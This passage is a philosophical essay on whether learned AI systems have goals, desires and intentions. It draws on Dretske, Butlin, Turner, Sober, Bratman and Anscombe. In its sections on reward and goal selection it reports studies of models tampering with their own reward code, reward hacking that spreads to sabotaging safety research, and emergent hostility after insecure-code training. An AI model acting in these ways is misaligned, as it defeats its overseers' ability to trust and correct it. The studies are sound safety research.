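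Skinner held that only past consequences play a part in selection. A species has eyes because some of its ancestors saw better than others and were more likely to pass on the variation, not so that its members can see better. Similarly, a rat presses a lever because food followed earlier presses. The food that the next press will bring only resembles that earlier food and is not what the press is for. This explains why the rat keeps pressing for a while after the experimenter has disconnected the lever, even though no more food will come.

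He also objected to the idea that people store information about past rewards and consult it later. In his view, past rewards changed people, and they now behave differently as a result. The policy-gradient example with actions A and B fits this description. The reward made A more probable, and afterwards the system contained two new scores but no record of the reward.

Most defenders of purpose accept that a future event can't cause a present action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she expects rain acts on an expectation she has now, even if the day stays dry. Conditioning may explain how she came to have such expectations or to act on them. Skinner's account of where a disposition comes from therefore leaves open whether it works through a representation of the future. If it does, that account and an explanation by purpose can both be true.

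### Dretske on what a state indicates

The American philosopher Fred Dretske used the same kind of learning to explain how thoughts can govern behaviour. His problem was that a thing's meaning often has no effect on what it causes. When a soprano shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness of her singing break it, and the meaning of her words plays no part. Similarly, if a belief is a brain state, its electrical and chemical properties might produce all of its effects, and what the belief is about would make no difference.

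Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that content makes a difference during learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account as three conditions. The system has internal states correlated with some feature of its surroundings, it learns to produce a certain output when in those states, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and each rewarded peck strengthens the connection between that state and pecking. If the state had been correlated with grey pebbles instead, the connection would not have formed. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now causes pecking. For Dretske, this makes the state a simple belief that there are red pellets ahead.

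This explanation gives what Dretske called a structuring cause, as opposed to a triggering cause. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is someone pressing the button. The structuring cause is the electrician's work, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than turning on a light. A critic might object that content then explains only how the bird's brain got its wiring, and that the wiring produces the pecking. But when we ask why the bird pecks at red things rather than grey ones, we are asking how it got that wiring.

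Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or an engineer could have set up the same connection. One answer is that if Dretske didn't require learning, he would have to count far too many things as agents. A thermostat might qualify, because it has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. So might the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, since it must have some state that correlates with the season. Butlin also suggests that learning matters because an agent should depend to some degree on what it has learned, and not only on what its designers knew.

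Even with the restriction, Butlin thinks the account is too generous. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned from its errors to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and makes it output "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Dretske may have explained how a network could acquire something like a belief, but an intention also seems to require something like a desire.

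### Schroeder on desire and reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder observed that desires have three familiar effects: they move us to act, we feel pleasure when we satisfy them, and getting what we want reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Schroeder treated the third, reward, as essential to desire, whereas many philosophers choose motivation. Roughly, someone desires a thing if their representations of it tend to produce a reward signal, defined as whatever drives a certain kind of unconscious learning. In people, he identified this signal with the release of dopamine by neurons deep in the brain. On this view, a father wants his daughter to do well at school if the thought that she is doing well contributes to that signal.

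The theory explains how people can want things they can do nothing about, such as good weather for a friend's wedding. Its drawback is that a person who lost the capacity for this kind of learning would lose all her desires, even if she went on seeking food and company exactly as before. Butlin has a different complaint. In the abstract of *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) on PhilPeople, he says his account improves on Schroeder's by sharply separating desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food.

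Whether a network has desires under Schroeder's theory depends largely on where we draw the system's boundary. In a video game, the reward is usually the change in score, which the training program reads from the game. The network may represent a ball or a wall, but those representations do not produce the reward. For a chatbot, the reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, which has learned to predict how human raters will judge an answer. The reward model's representations of the answer do produce the reward, but the reward model is not part of the chatbot. The two networks and the training program together come closer to meeting Schroeder's definition, but people who talk to the chatbot are not talking to that larger system. Once the developers fix the weights, the learning stops, and on a strict reading of the theory, any desires stop too.

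### Butlin's steps from feedback to reasons

Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. In supervised learning, or training by error, a network's outputs don't affect which input comes next. AlexNet gets the same next picture whether it labels the current one a panda or a bus. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a system's actions usually help determine its next situation. An action that brings no immediate reward may still be worth taking because it leads to a situation in which the system can get a lot of reward.

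His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN estimates how much total reward will follow each action in each situation and selects the action with the highest estimate. Nobody tells it the true totals. After each action, the training program moves the estimate in the direction of an error, which equals

reward + discount × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate.

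The discount makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player in a hallway can either pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a vault. In the vault it can take a treasure worth 10, which also ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each correction covers half of the error. The first time the player opens the door, the estimate for opening it stays at 0 because the estimate for the vault is still 0. When the player then takes the treasure, the error is 10, so the estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time the player opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the player will now prefer the door, even though opening it earns nothing.

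Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, because the system learned to open the door as a result of what opening it makes possible. The system also comes a little closer to fitting Schroeder's account of desire, since its own estimate for the vault helped drive the learning.

On Butlin's definition, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, so it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The table shows how the definition applies to several cases.

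| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs did not affect its later inputs |
| DQN | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later reward |
| A planner with a ready-made model of its surroundings | No | It looks ahead but has not learned anything |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its situation never changes, so no action opens up others |
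| A reward-trained system whose weights are now fixed | Yes | Its past learning still explains its outputs |
| A network trained by error to copy DQN's moves | No | Instrumental value shaped its examples but not its own learning |

The verdict on the copy is hard to accept, because the copy and the original could make the same moves in every game. Butlin accepts it because he thinks agency depends on history. For the same reason, he would deny that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, was an agent from the start. He adds that an account based only on what happens at the moment of action would have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But if the copy also has the original's estimates of what each action leads to, it is hard to see why only the original should have a purpose. Perhaps a system's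 history is good evidence that it has a goal, but is not part of what having a goal is.

Butlin held that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. In training, the next word comes from the text whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to write one word in order to prepare for another. Models trained by reward are harder to classify. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, treated each exchange as a bandit problem, which is the slot-machine case in the table. The model gave an answer and received a score, and the episode ended. Described that way, the model fails Butlin's test because its output doesn't affect its later input. But each word it wrote became part of its next input, and the score depended on the whole answer, so it arguably passes if we count each word as an action. Developers now also reward models for completing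 long tasks in which they run commands and read the results. In those tasks, outputs affect later inputs whether we count words or whole answers as actions.

A more demanding kind of agency appears in systems that learn a model of their actions' consequences and use it to search ahead before they act. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that we may reasonably describe such systems as acting for reasons. According to Dung's summary of the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, these systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts.

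Dung objects that this is only control by expected outcomes. Philosophers usually require reasons to be beliefs and desires that belong to the person, whereas the brain also calculates the results of movements in ways the person can't reflect on. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether an intentional agent must meet these conditions. A dog that fetches its lead to get a walk probably can't reflect on its reasons, but most people would say it fetched the lead on purpose.

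In *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025), Butlin examined programs that combine a language model with other components, such as a memory and tools. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini had argued that some of these programs have beliefs and desires. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, they are not obviously even agents, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. Butlin concluded that they can be agents without having desires. Suppose a program's memory contains the sentence "Tom wants to plant an orchard", and the language model continues the story with Tom buying apple trees. The sentence affects what the program does, but perhaps only in the way that a note about a character affects what a novelist writes.

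Of these kinds of agency, only agency with forward search comes close to intention. A minimal agent produces an output because of what similar outputs led to in the past, but it need not represent any outcome when it acts. Butlin distinguishes having a goal in this minimal sense from having a goal in mind. A system that searches forward represents where each action leads and how valuable that result is, and these representations together cause the action. This resembles Davidson's pairing of belief and desire. The system may still not be committed to any course of action, because it can run a new search at every step.

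### Reward as shaper and reward as aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained with reward won't necessarily come to want reward. Suppose a household robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, which are likely to concern rubbish and bins. The reward itself is a number in the training program, which the robot may never represent. The robot could come to want reward, and clean only to get it, if thoughts about reward had led to rewarded actions, but nothing guarantees this. People can also expect something to be rewarding without wanting it, as many do with heroin.

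Ward and colleagues' test can make Turner's claim more precise. If the robot cleans to get reward, it should stop cleaning once we guarantee it the reward whatever it does. But a robot with fixed weights and no information about its reward can't respond to the guarantee, so by this test it isn't cleaning to get reward.

The online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends the point to systems that predict their rewards and plan accordingly. It compares such a system to an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. If the agent wants something more or less than the resulting reward warrants, the demon adjusts the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. The agent may come to want food, friendship or, if it is thinking about reward, reward itself.

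However, the demon acts only when the reward is a surprise. If a child has learned to expect 10 units of reward from sweets and gets 10, the demon has nothing to correct. Learning later that sweets also cause certain signals in her brain won't make her want those signals, because her desire for sweets already predicts the reward. The essay therefore suggests that a desire for reward is possible but would probably be one desire among many.

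This does not undermine Schroeder's theory, which holds that a person wants the thing whose representation produces the reward signal, such as a daughter's success, rather than the signal itself.

Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, so it excludes the preferences of someone who can't compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. Even when preferences satisfy all five, the hypothesis implies only that a designer can express a goal as a reward, not that the trained system will adopt that goal or want reward.

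Turner's conclusion is least secure for language models, which train on a great deal of text about reward and can represent it. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), rewarded a model for exploiting flaws in a series of tasks, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training did so in none of 100,000. This result is compatible with Turner's account of the mechanism, because the training strengthened ways of getting a high score by any means, but it shows that the mechanism doesn't prevent a system from acting on its own reward.

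### Which goal did training select?

If a system doesn't want reward, we might say it wants whatever training selected it for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought selection could not settle such matters. He argued this about evolution in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and, with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

Frogs snap at flies. Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing in their ponds is a fly. Frogs that aim at flies and frogs that aim at small, dark, moving things will then eat the same meals and leave equally many offspring. A breeder could select for one trait rather than the other, because she can think of one without the other, but natural selection has no mind. Perhaps evolution would have favoured the frogs that aim at flies if some of those things hadn't been flies, but Fodor replied that they all were, and that a mindless process can't respond to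 what would have happened. Only laws about which traits succeed could then distinguish the two traits, and he didn't believe there were any such laws.

Elliott Sober had already offered a way to draw the distinction without appealing to a mind, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a toy containing balls of several sizes and a stack of shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and all of these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size, not its colour, causes it to fall through. In the same way, evolution selected hearts for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, although they do both.

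This is a good reply to Fodor when one feature is a cause and the other merely accompanies it. The frog is a harder case because both features are causes, at different points in the process. Flies kept the frogs alive, but the frogs' eyes and brains responded to small, dark, moving things.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a similar case, the CoinRun system that kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. In training, the coin was always at the end, and reaching the coin earned the reward. In Sober's terms, training selected for getting the coin.

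We can use Sober's distinction to identify which outcome caused the reward, but not which disposition the reward strengthened. On the training levels, dispositions to run to the end and to seek the coin would have produced nearly the same moves and the same reward. Something other than the reward must therefore have determined which disposition the network learned. Running to the end may have been easier to learn.

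More varied training can also break the tie. If the coin lies elsewhere on 2 of every 100 levels, a system that runs to the end and misses it both times gets 98 coins, while a coin-seeker gets 100. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin on as few as 2% of training levels made the system much more likely to go after it. But varying the training only rules out the alternatives that somebody thought to vary. They trained another system to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem.

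The same problem arises in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on one selected set. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write it without becoming hostile elsewhere. The first set of examples fitted both a habit of writing insecure code and a general readiness to harm people, and training apparently strengthened both.

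This was training by error, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar effect with reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, so rewarding the same behaviour had strengthened different dispositions under different instructions.

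We therefore can't safely infer a system's goal from its reward, although experiments after training can narrow down the possible goals. It is also unclear what would have the goal. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Butlin and others draw on emergent misalignment to ask which entities associated with a language model, if any, we should identify as minds. The candidates include personas and particular running instances of a model.

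### Functions acquired in later training

Even if training leaves a system's goals unsettled, it may give functions to the system's parts. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the function of a part is whatever it did that led selection to preserve it. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea in extending this view to learning. They can't count everything that persists because of its effects, since a leak in a gas hose may persist only because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, and poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning from feedback because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can produce an outcome reliably in varying conditions. Butlin attributes the resulting functions to features such as combinations of weights, and goals to whole systems.

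Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025). They argue that later training can give a model's internal states functions that training on text alone might seem unable to give them. After training on text alone, a state that goes with mentions of Paris might seem to have only the function of helping to predict text, and not that of tracking the city. If raters then reward true answers, a state may persist because it carries information about the world. Millière and Buckner make the related point that fine-tuning (further training after the model has learned to predict text) optimises models for functions beyond prediction. Penguins' wings changed function in a similar way, since they once persisted because they helped in flying and now persist because they help in swimming.

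Raters can reward only what seems true to them. If true answers and convincing answers always coincide in training, reward can't favour a state that tracks the truth over one that tracks what raters will believe, which is Fodor's problem again. An independent check, such as running a program to see whether it works, makes true answers easier to separate from convincing ones. A state that later training leaves unchanged presumably gets no new function from that training. A state with the function of tracking Paris would at most resemble a belief about Paris. Having a function isn't enough to make the model want anything, since a heart has a function but no goals.

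### Does gradient descent intend anything?

Gradient descent passed Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention, but it has intentions only in the sense that a thermostat intends to keep a room warm. If intending an outcome requires representing it, ordinary gradient descent has no intentions. At each step, the training program represents how small changes to the weights would affect the error, but not the network that will eventually result or the other networks that could have resulted.

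Suppose a network has one weight and an error of 5. If the weight decreases, the error falls to 4 and then rises again. If the weight increases, the error rises to 6 and then falls to 0. With small steps, gradient descent decreases the weight and stops at an error of 4. An engineer who intended to reach the lowest error would increase the weight after learning that the error later falls to 0, but the update rule has no way to use that information.

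Gradient descent is not an agent by Butlin's definition either, because engineers wrote its rule and the rule does not change in response to the results of its steps. It does have a function, which comes from the engineers' purposes, just as a sieve has the function of separating large things from small ones.

Dennett thought that evolution produces designs for which there are reasons, even though nobody had those reasons in mind. One could likewise say that a network contains an edge detector because detecting edges reduces error. That explains why the detector is there, but nobody put it there for that reason, as an intention would require.

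The answer might differ for other training methods. Some researchers have trained networks to update the weights of other networks, judging the updating networks by how well the whole process turns out. Such a learned optimiser could learn to make updates that leave the error higher now but lower later. It might then be a minimal agent on Butlin's definition, though it would still need to represent an outcome to have an intention.

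### Desire and moral status

According to one theory of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If that is right, it matters morally whether learned systems have desires. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is part of a project on how companies could assess AI systems for both consciousness and robust agency. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Shulman puts less weight on consciousness than on desires, preferences and interests. According to Veit in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a system can have wellbeing even if there is nothing it is like to be that system. Their opponents hold that only conscious beings benefit from having their desires satisfied.

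Much therefore depends on what counts as a desire. If every minimal agent had desires, and satisfying them were enough for welfare, then scoring points would make an Atari-playing program's life go better, and switching it off during a game might harm it. Few people would accept this. They could avoid the conclusion by requiring consciousness or by denying that a minimal goal is a desire. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* takes the second approach, proposing that complex desires must consist of simpler ones. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, seem to lack this structure and so do not "really care" about winning. On Schroeder's theory, a chatbot could have desires only while it was still learning, if at all.

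Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it. If so, we would have to ask whether a system governs itself, as well as whether it gets what it wants.

Even if we think a system has desires, we need to know what it wants in order to benefit it. If the CoinRun player wanted coins, we could benefit it by putting one in its path. If it wanted to reach the end of the level, the coin would not benefit it, and if it wanted reward, we could satisfy it by changing a number in the training program. Its record of rewards in training could be the same in all three cases.

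## Intention as commitment to a plan

A system can represent several outcomes and value some above others without having decided which to pursue. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), argued that intentions are states of mind that settle what we will do and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. He developed this planning theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view that intending is a plan-like state but calls it overwhelmingly predominant.

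### Settling what to do

Suppose Ruth wants to paint her fence on Saturday and also wants to go walking with a friend that day. She can reasonably want both, even though she knows she can't do both. Once she intends to paint, her intention affects what she does in ways that even a strong desire need not. She has to work out how to get the painting done, which includes buying paint by Friday. She turns down the walk because it conflicts with her plan. She doesn't reconsider the plan every morning, though a forecast of rain might make her do so. On Saturday, if nothing gets in the way, she starts painting.

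Her plan is partial, since she can choose the colour when she is in the shop. But her intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry out all of them if her beliefs were true. Bratman does not require her to believe that she will succeed. Bratman himself might intend to stop at the bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bike.

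The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman objected to Davidson's later view that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman's objection was that people can choose between options they know to be equally good. Suppose two routes home are equally quick. If intending to take a route meant judging it better than the other, nobody could intend to take either. If it meant only judging it no worse, a person could intend to take both at once. A person could choose by tossing a coin, but the result would be an intention only if it then guided what they did next. The same would hold for a program that picks an option at random.

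### Why a limited agent needs plans

An agent with unlimited time and attention could work out the best action afresh at every moment. People can't, and Bratman thinks this is why they need intentions. Before a party, a driver whose judgement will be worse by midnight can decide to leave the car at home. Someone can write a book over three years because each day's work relies on earlier decisions. Friends can meet for lunch because each can count on the other to turn up.

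These benefits depend on people not reconsidering too readily, but it is less clear why Ruth should keep to a plan on an occasion when doing so doesn't benefit her. If having decided were itself a reason to act, foolishly deciding to do something could be enough to justify doing it. If only the general habit of keeping to plans is beneficial, the habit will sometimes lead people to act against their reasons. Bratman later added that consistent plans are part of governing oneself. He also accepted that a person who intends an end but not the necessary means can fix this by giving up the end. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think there are no special requirements on intentions, only reasons for and against actions. This dispute matters less for learned systems, because we can ask whether a system has states that persist and exclude rival plans without deciding whether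 it ought to have them.

### Intending and foreseeing

Bratman's best-known example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints from the 1987 book, concerns two pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a great deal, but has concluded that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

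The difference would show if both pilots learned that the school would be closed on the day of the raid. Terror Bomber would have to find another day or target, while Strategic Bomber could go ahead. Unlike Strategic Bomber, Terror Bomber also has to find out when the children are in class and avoid any other operation that would make the town evacuate them. Ward and colleagues' test gives the same result. If the children were certain to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the plant.

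Many people use the example to argue that Strategic Bomber's raid might be permissible when Terror Bomber's is not. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, replies that the example leaves too much open to support this. For instance, the two pilots' worlds may differ in other ways that might explain the moral difference. Bratman was mainly interested in the pilots' psychology, but Di Nucci thinks the example underdescribes that too. This is a fair complaint, since we need to know what each pilot would do if his plans went wrong.

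In an earlier example, Bratman describes a marathon runner who expects to wear down his sneakers but doesn't look for ways to do so. The runner doesn't normally check their condition as he runs. He might if he were using the wear to judge how far he had gone, but he still wouldn't intend to wear them down. So if an agent doesn't track an outcome, that is evidence that it doesn't intend it, but tracking an outcome is not enough for intending it. Finding that a network monitors some quantity therefore doesn't show that it intends to change that quantity.

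Bratman thinks a runner who notices that he is wearing down his heirloom sneakers does so intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to. We call acts intentional partly to hold people responsible for them, whereas we ascribe intentions to explain how people reason and to predict what they will do next. This difference would explain the verdict in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on the man who pumps poisoned water.

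### Choice with commitment

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into a formal logic that could also serve as a specification for artificial agents. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses the definition in their title. The choice is a goal the agent has adopted, and the commitment is a rule about when the agent may drop it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) explains that a "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee for Ann, who then goes home. A fanatical robot still brings the coffee to her desk, but a robot whose commitment depends on Ann's wanting the coffee gives up once it learns that she has left.

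The "BDI" in Rao and Georgeff's title stands for belief, desire and intention, the three kinds of state such programs contain. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described an early example, a mobile robot whose control system represented all three explicitly so that it could reason about them. A typical BDI program runs in a cycle. It updates its beliefs from its sensors, works out which goals it could pursue alongside its present intentions, and adopts one. It then takes a suitable plan from a library its programmers wrote, carries out the next step and checks whether to continue.

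The planning theory gives us little reason to deny that the entries in a program's list of "intentions" are simple intentions if they persist, lead the program to look for ways to achieve them, and exclude incompatible goals. If the program ignored the list when choosing its next step, the entries would not be intentions, despite the label.

A trained network has no such list unless somebody adds one. A state that did the same job would have to form during training because it reduced error or raised reward. Training on long tasks might favour such a state, since a system that changes its approach every few steps will rarely finish. However, a network could also seem committed because it keeps computing the same answer from similar input. To tell the difference, we could offer it a slightly better alternative halfway through a task. A system that only recalculates should switch as soon as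 it rates the alternative higher, whereas a committed one should tend to carry on unless the improvement is large enough to justify reconsidering.

### Five marks of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams has drawn five marks of intention from this literature to test language models. He explains them in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. One mark is directive function, the direction of fit of Anscombe's shopping list. If I intend to put beer in the fridge and there is none in it, I should go and get some.

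Two more marks of human intentions are that they vary widely in time scale and in abstraction. Someone can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties. A dancer may intend a precise sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job it will be.

Williams uses "commitment" to cover both settling a question and keeping it settled. Someone may want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight. If she intends to eat the cake, she has decided between these desires and won't change her mind without some reason. The remaining mark of intention is its role in planning. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to choose a destination, buy tickets, and turn down anything that would keep him at home.

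Williams doesn't offer these marks as an agreed definition. He thinks a state could have only some of them, or have them to some degree, so it may be unclear whether it is an intention. According to the abstract of his paper on PhilPeople, the result for language models is mixed. A desire can also have directive function, so an intention differs from a desire mainly in commitment and planning.

### Two targets, one hit

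Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do that very thing. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and steering a missile towards a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the games are linked so that both shut down if both missiles are about to hit. He therefore cannot hit both targets.

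Trying for both can still be sensible. Suppose he has a 30% chance of winning either game if he plays it alone, and the two attempts are independent. If he plays both, the chance that exactly one missile is on course is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%.

Now suppose he hits target 1, by skill and in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. He would then have had two intentions he knew he couldn't carry out together, which is as irrational as planning to paint the fence and go walking at the same time. Yet his strategy was reasonable. Bratman concludes that he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. Perhaps he intended to try for each target, or to hit one of the two.

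A defender of the Simple View could say that all he did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman accepts this for someone who fires a single gun at two targets close together. But in his own case, the sight of target 1 guided one hand and the sight of target 2 guided the other, and he stopped trying to hit target 1 because he saw that he had hit it.

Hugh McCann objected that Bratman needs too many states that resemble intentions. On Bratman's account, the player has no intention to hit target 1, but he has another state that guides the missile just as that intention would. We could say instead that the player intends to hit each target and that the rule against incompatible intentions has exceptions. Other philosophers suggest that he has a partial intention to hit each, much as someone can partly believe that it will rain.

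Suppose researchers searched a language model for an intention to write a particular sentence and found none. On the Simple View, the model would not have written the sentence intentionally. On Bratman's view, it might have written it intentionally while carrying out a broader intention, such as answering the user's question. Similarly, he argues that a skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot may stop on his left foot intentionally without intending to, because his plans don't go into that much detail. But the player does intend to take the shot, so the model would still need some broader intention.

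### Hawks, babies and a thrown ball

A baby may pull a blanket towards her to get the toy lying on it, and she seems to do so on purpose. But babies don't plan days ahead, and neither do hawks. If every intentional action requires an intention, and intentions are parts of plans, it is hard to see how babies or hawks could do anything intentionally.

A planning theorist can reply that animals and babies have short-range intentions. The podcast's host suggests that some animals may have intentions only about the next few minutes. The hawk settles on one pigeon, ignores the others and changes course when the pigeon turns. The baby pulls the blanket to get the toy. These intentions would extend only a little way in time, involve little abstraction and play only a small part in planning. But a missile that locks on to one target also ignores the others and corrects its course. To credit the hawk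 with more than the missile has, we would need evidence that its choice of pigeon affects what else it sets out to do.

Alternatively, the theorist can accept that hawks and babies act on purpose without intending anything, and treat planning as a further ability that human adults have. Spontaneous acts also suggest that intentional action doesn't require a plan. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball, you may catch it intentionally, unlike the way you blink as it comes towards you, even though you hardly had time to form a plan. Bratman wondered whether the catch might carry out a general intention to protect yourself from flying objects. He left the matter open in 1984, but by 2000 he allowed that there can be intentional action without intention.

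After this concession, a theory of plans no longer explains what the catch and Ruth's painting have in common, even though Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to both. A chatbot's one-word answer is more like the catch than like painting a fence, so the lack of a plan behind it would not show that the chatbot didn't give the answer on purpose.

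## Intention as something the agent knows, experiences or answers for

In Anscombe's view, the agent knows what she is doing in both the catch and the painting, and the question "Why?" presupposes this knowledge. For her, an act needs nothing further, such as a plan, to be intentional. Other philosophers require that the agent could be conscious of its intention, or that it can answer morally for what it does.

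These three demands are distinct, though they are easy to treat as one because an adult who paints a fence on purpose usually meets them all. A cat stalking a bird is presumably conscious, but nobody blames it for killing the bird. A court can hold a company to a contract, although a company presumably has no experiences. A driver who reverses over a bicycle without looking has to answer for something she didn't know she was doing.

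### Knowing without looking

If a neighbour asks over the fence what Ruth is doing, she can say "painting" without checking, whereas the neighbour would have to look. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, a term she meant to exclude inference from evidence as well as looking. Ruth also knows without observation why she is painting. Someone whose leg jerks as she falls asleep knows without looking that it moved, but she can't know without observation what caused it.

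This kind of knowledge can extend beyond the agent's body. Anscombe considered a man who directs a building project he can't see, and who knows what the builders are putting up because he gives the orders. If they ignore his orders, it is hard to call this knowledge, though Anscombe would say the mistake is in the work rather than in his judgement, as with the shopper who comes home with margarine.

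The knowledge doesn't have to be a conscious belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether the agent has to be able to put it into words is less clear. Anscombe thought that animals have intentions but can't express them. In a passage quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), she wrote that a cat's movements in stalking a bird are hardly an expression of intention, any more than a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. Her view fits awkwardly with defining intentional action by a question no cat can answer, but it means that a system's failure to state an intention would not prove that it had none.

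The philosopher Paul Grice doubted that anyone could know what they will do without evidence. He thought such knowledge would make deciding a case of "licensed wishful thinking". In his view, we infer what we will do from our intentions and abilities. If he was right, the intention comes before the self-knowledge, so a system could have an intention without knowing it.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson argued against Anscombe that people sometimes do things on purpose without knowing that they are doing them. A man writing on carbon paper presses hard to make ten legible copies but isn't confident that he is succeeding. If he is in fact making ten copies, Davidson thought, he is certainly doing so intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a man makes a will to provide for his children and dies still doubting that it will work.

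Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that "making ten copies" describes something under way, just as Ruth can be painting the fence even if rain stops her halfway. In that sense the man does know that he is making ten copies, though he may have to go over the page again. Kneer, who also defends Anscombe, discusses an objection in *Success and Knowledge in action* that he considers even more powerful. It is that while the man is writing, there is not yet any fact about whether he will succeed, so he can't know that he will. The reply helps with this objection too. It is less convincing if the man has only one try.

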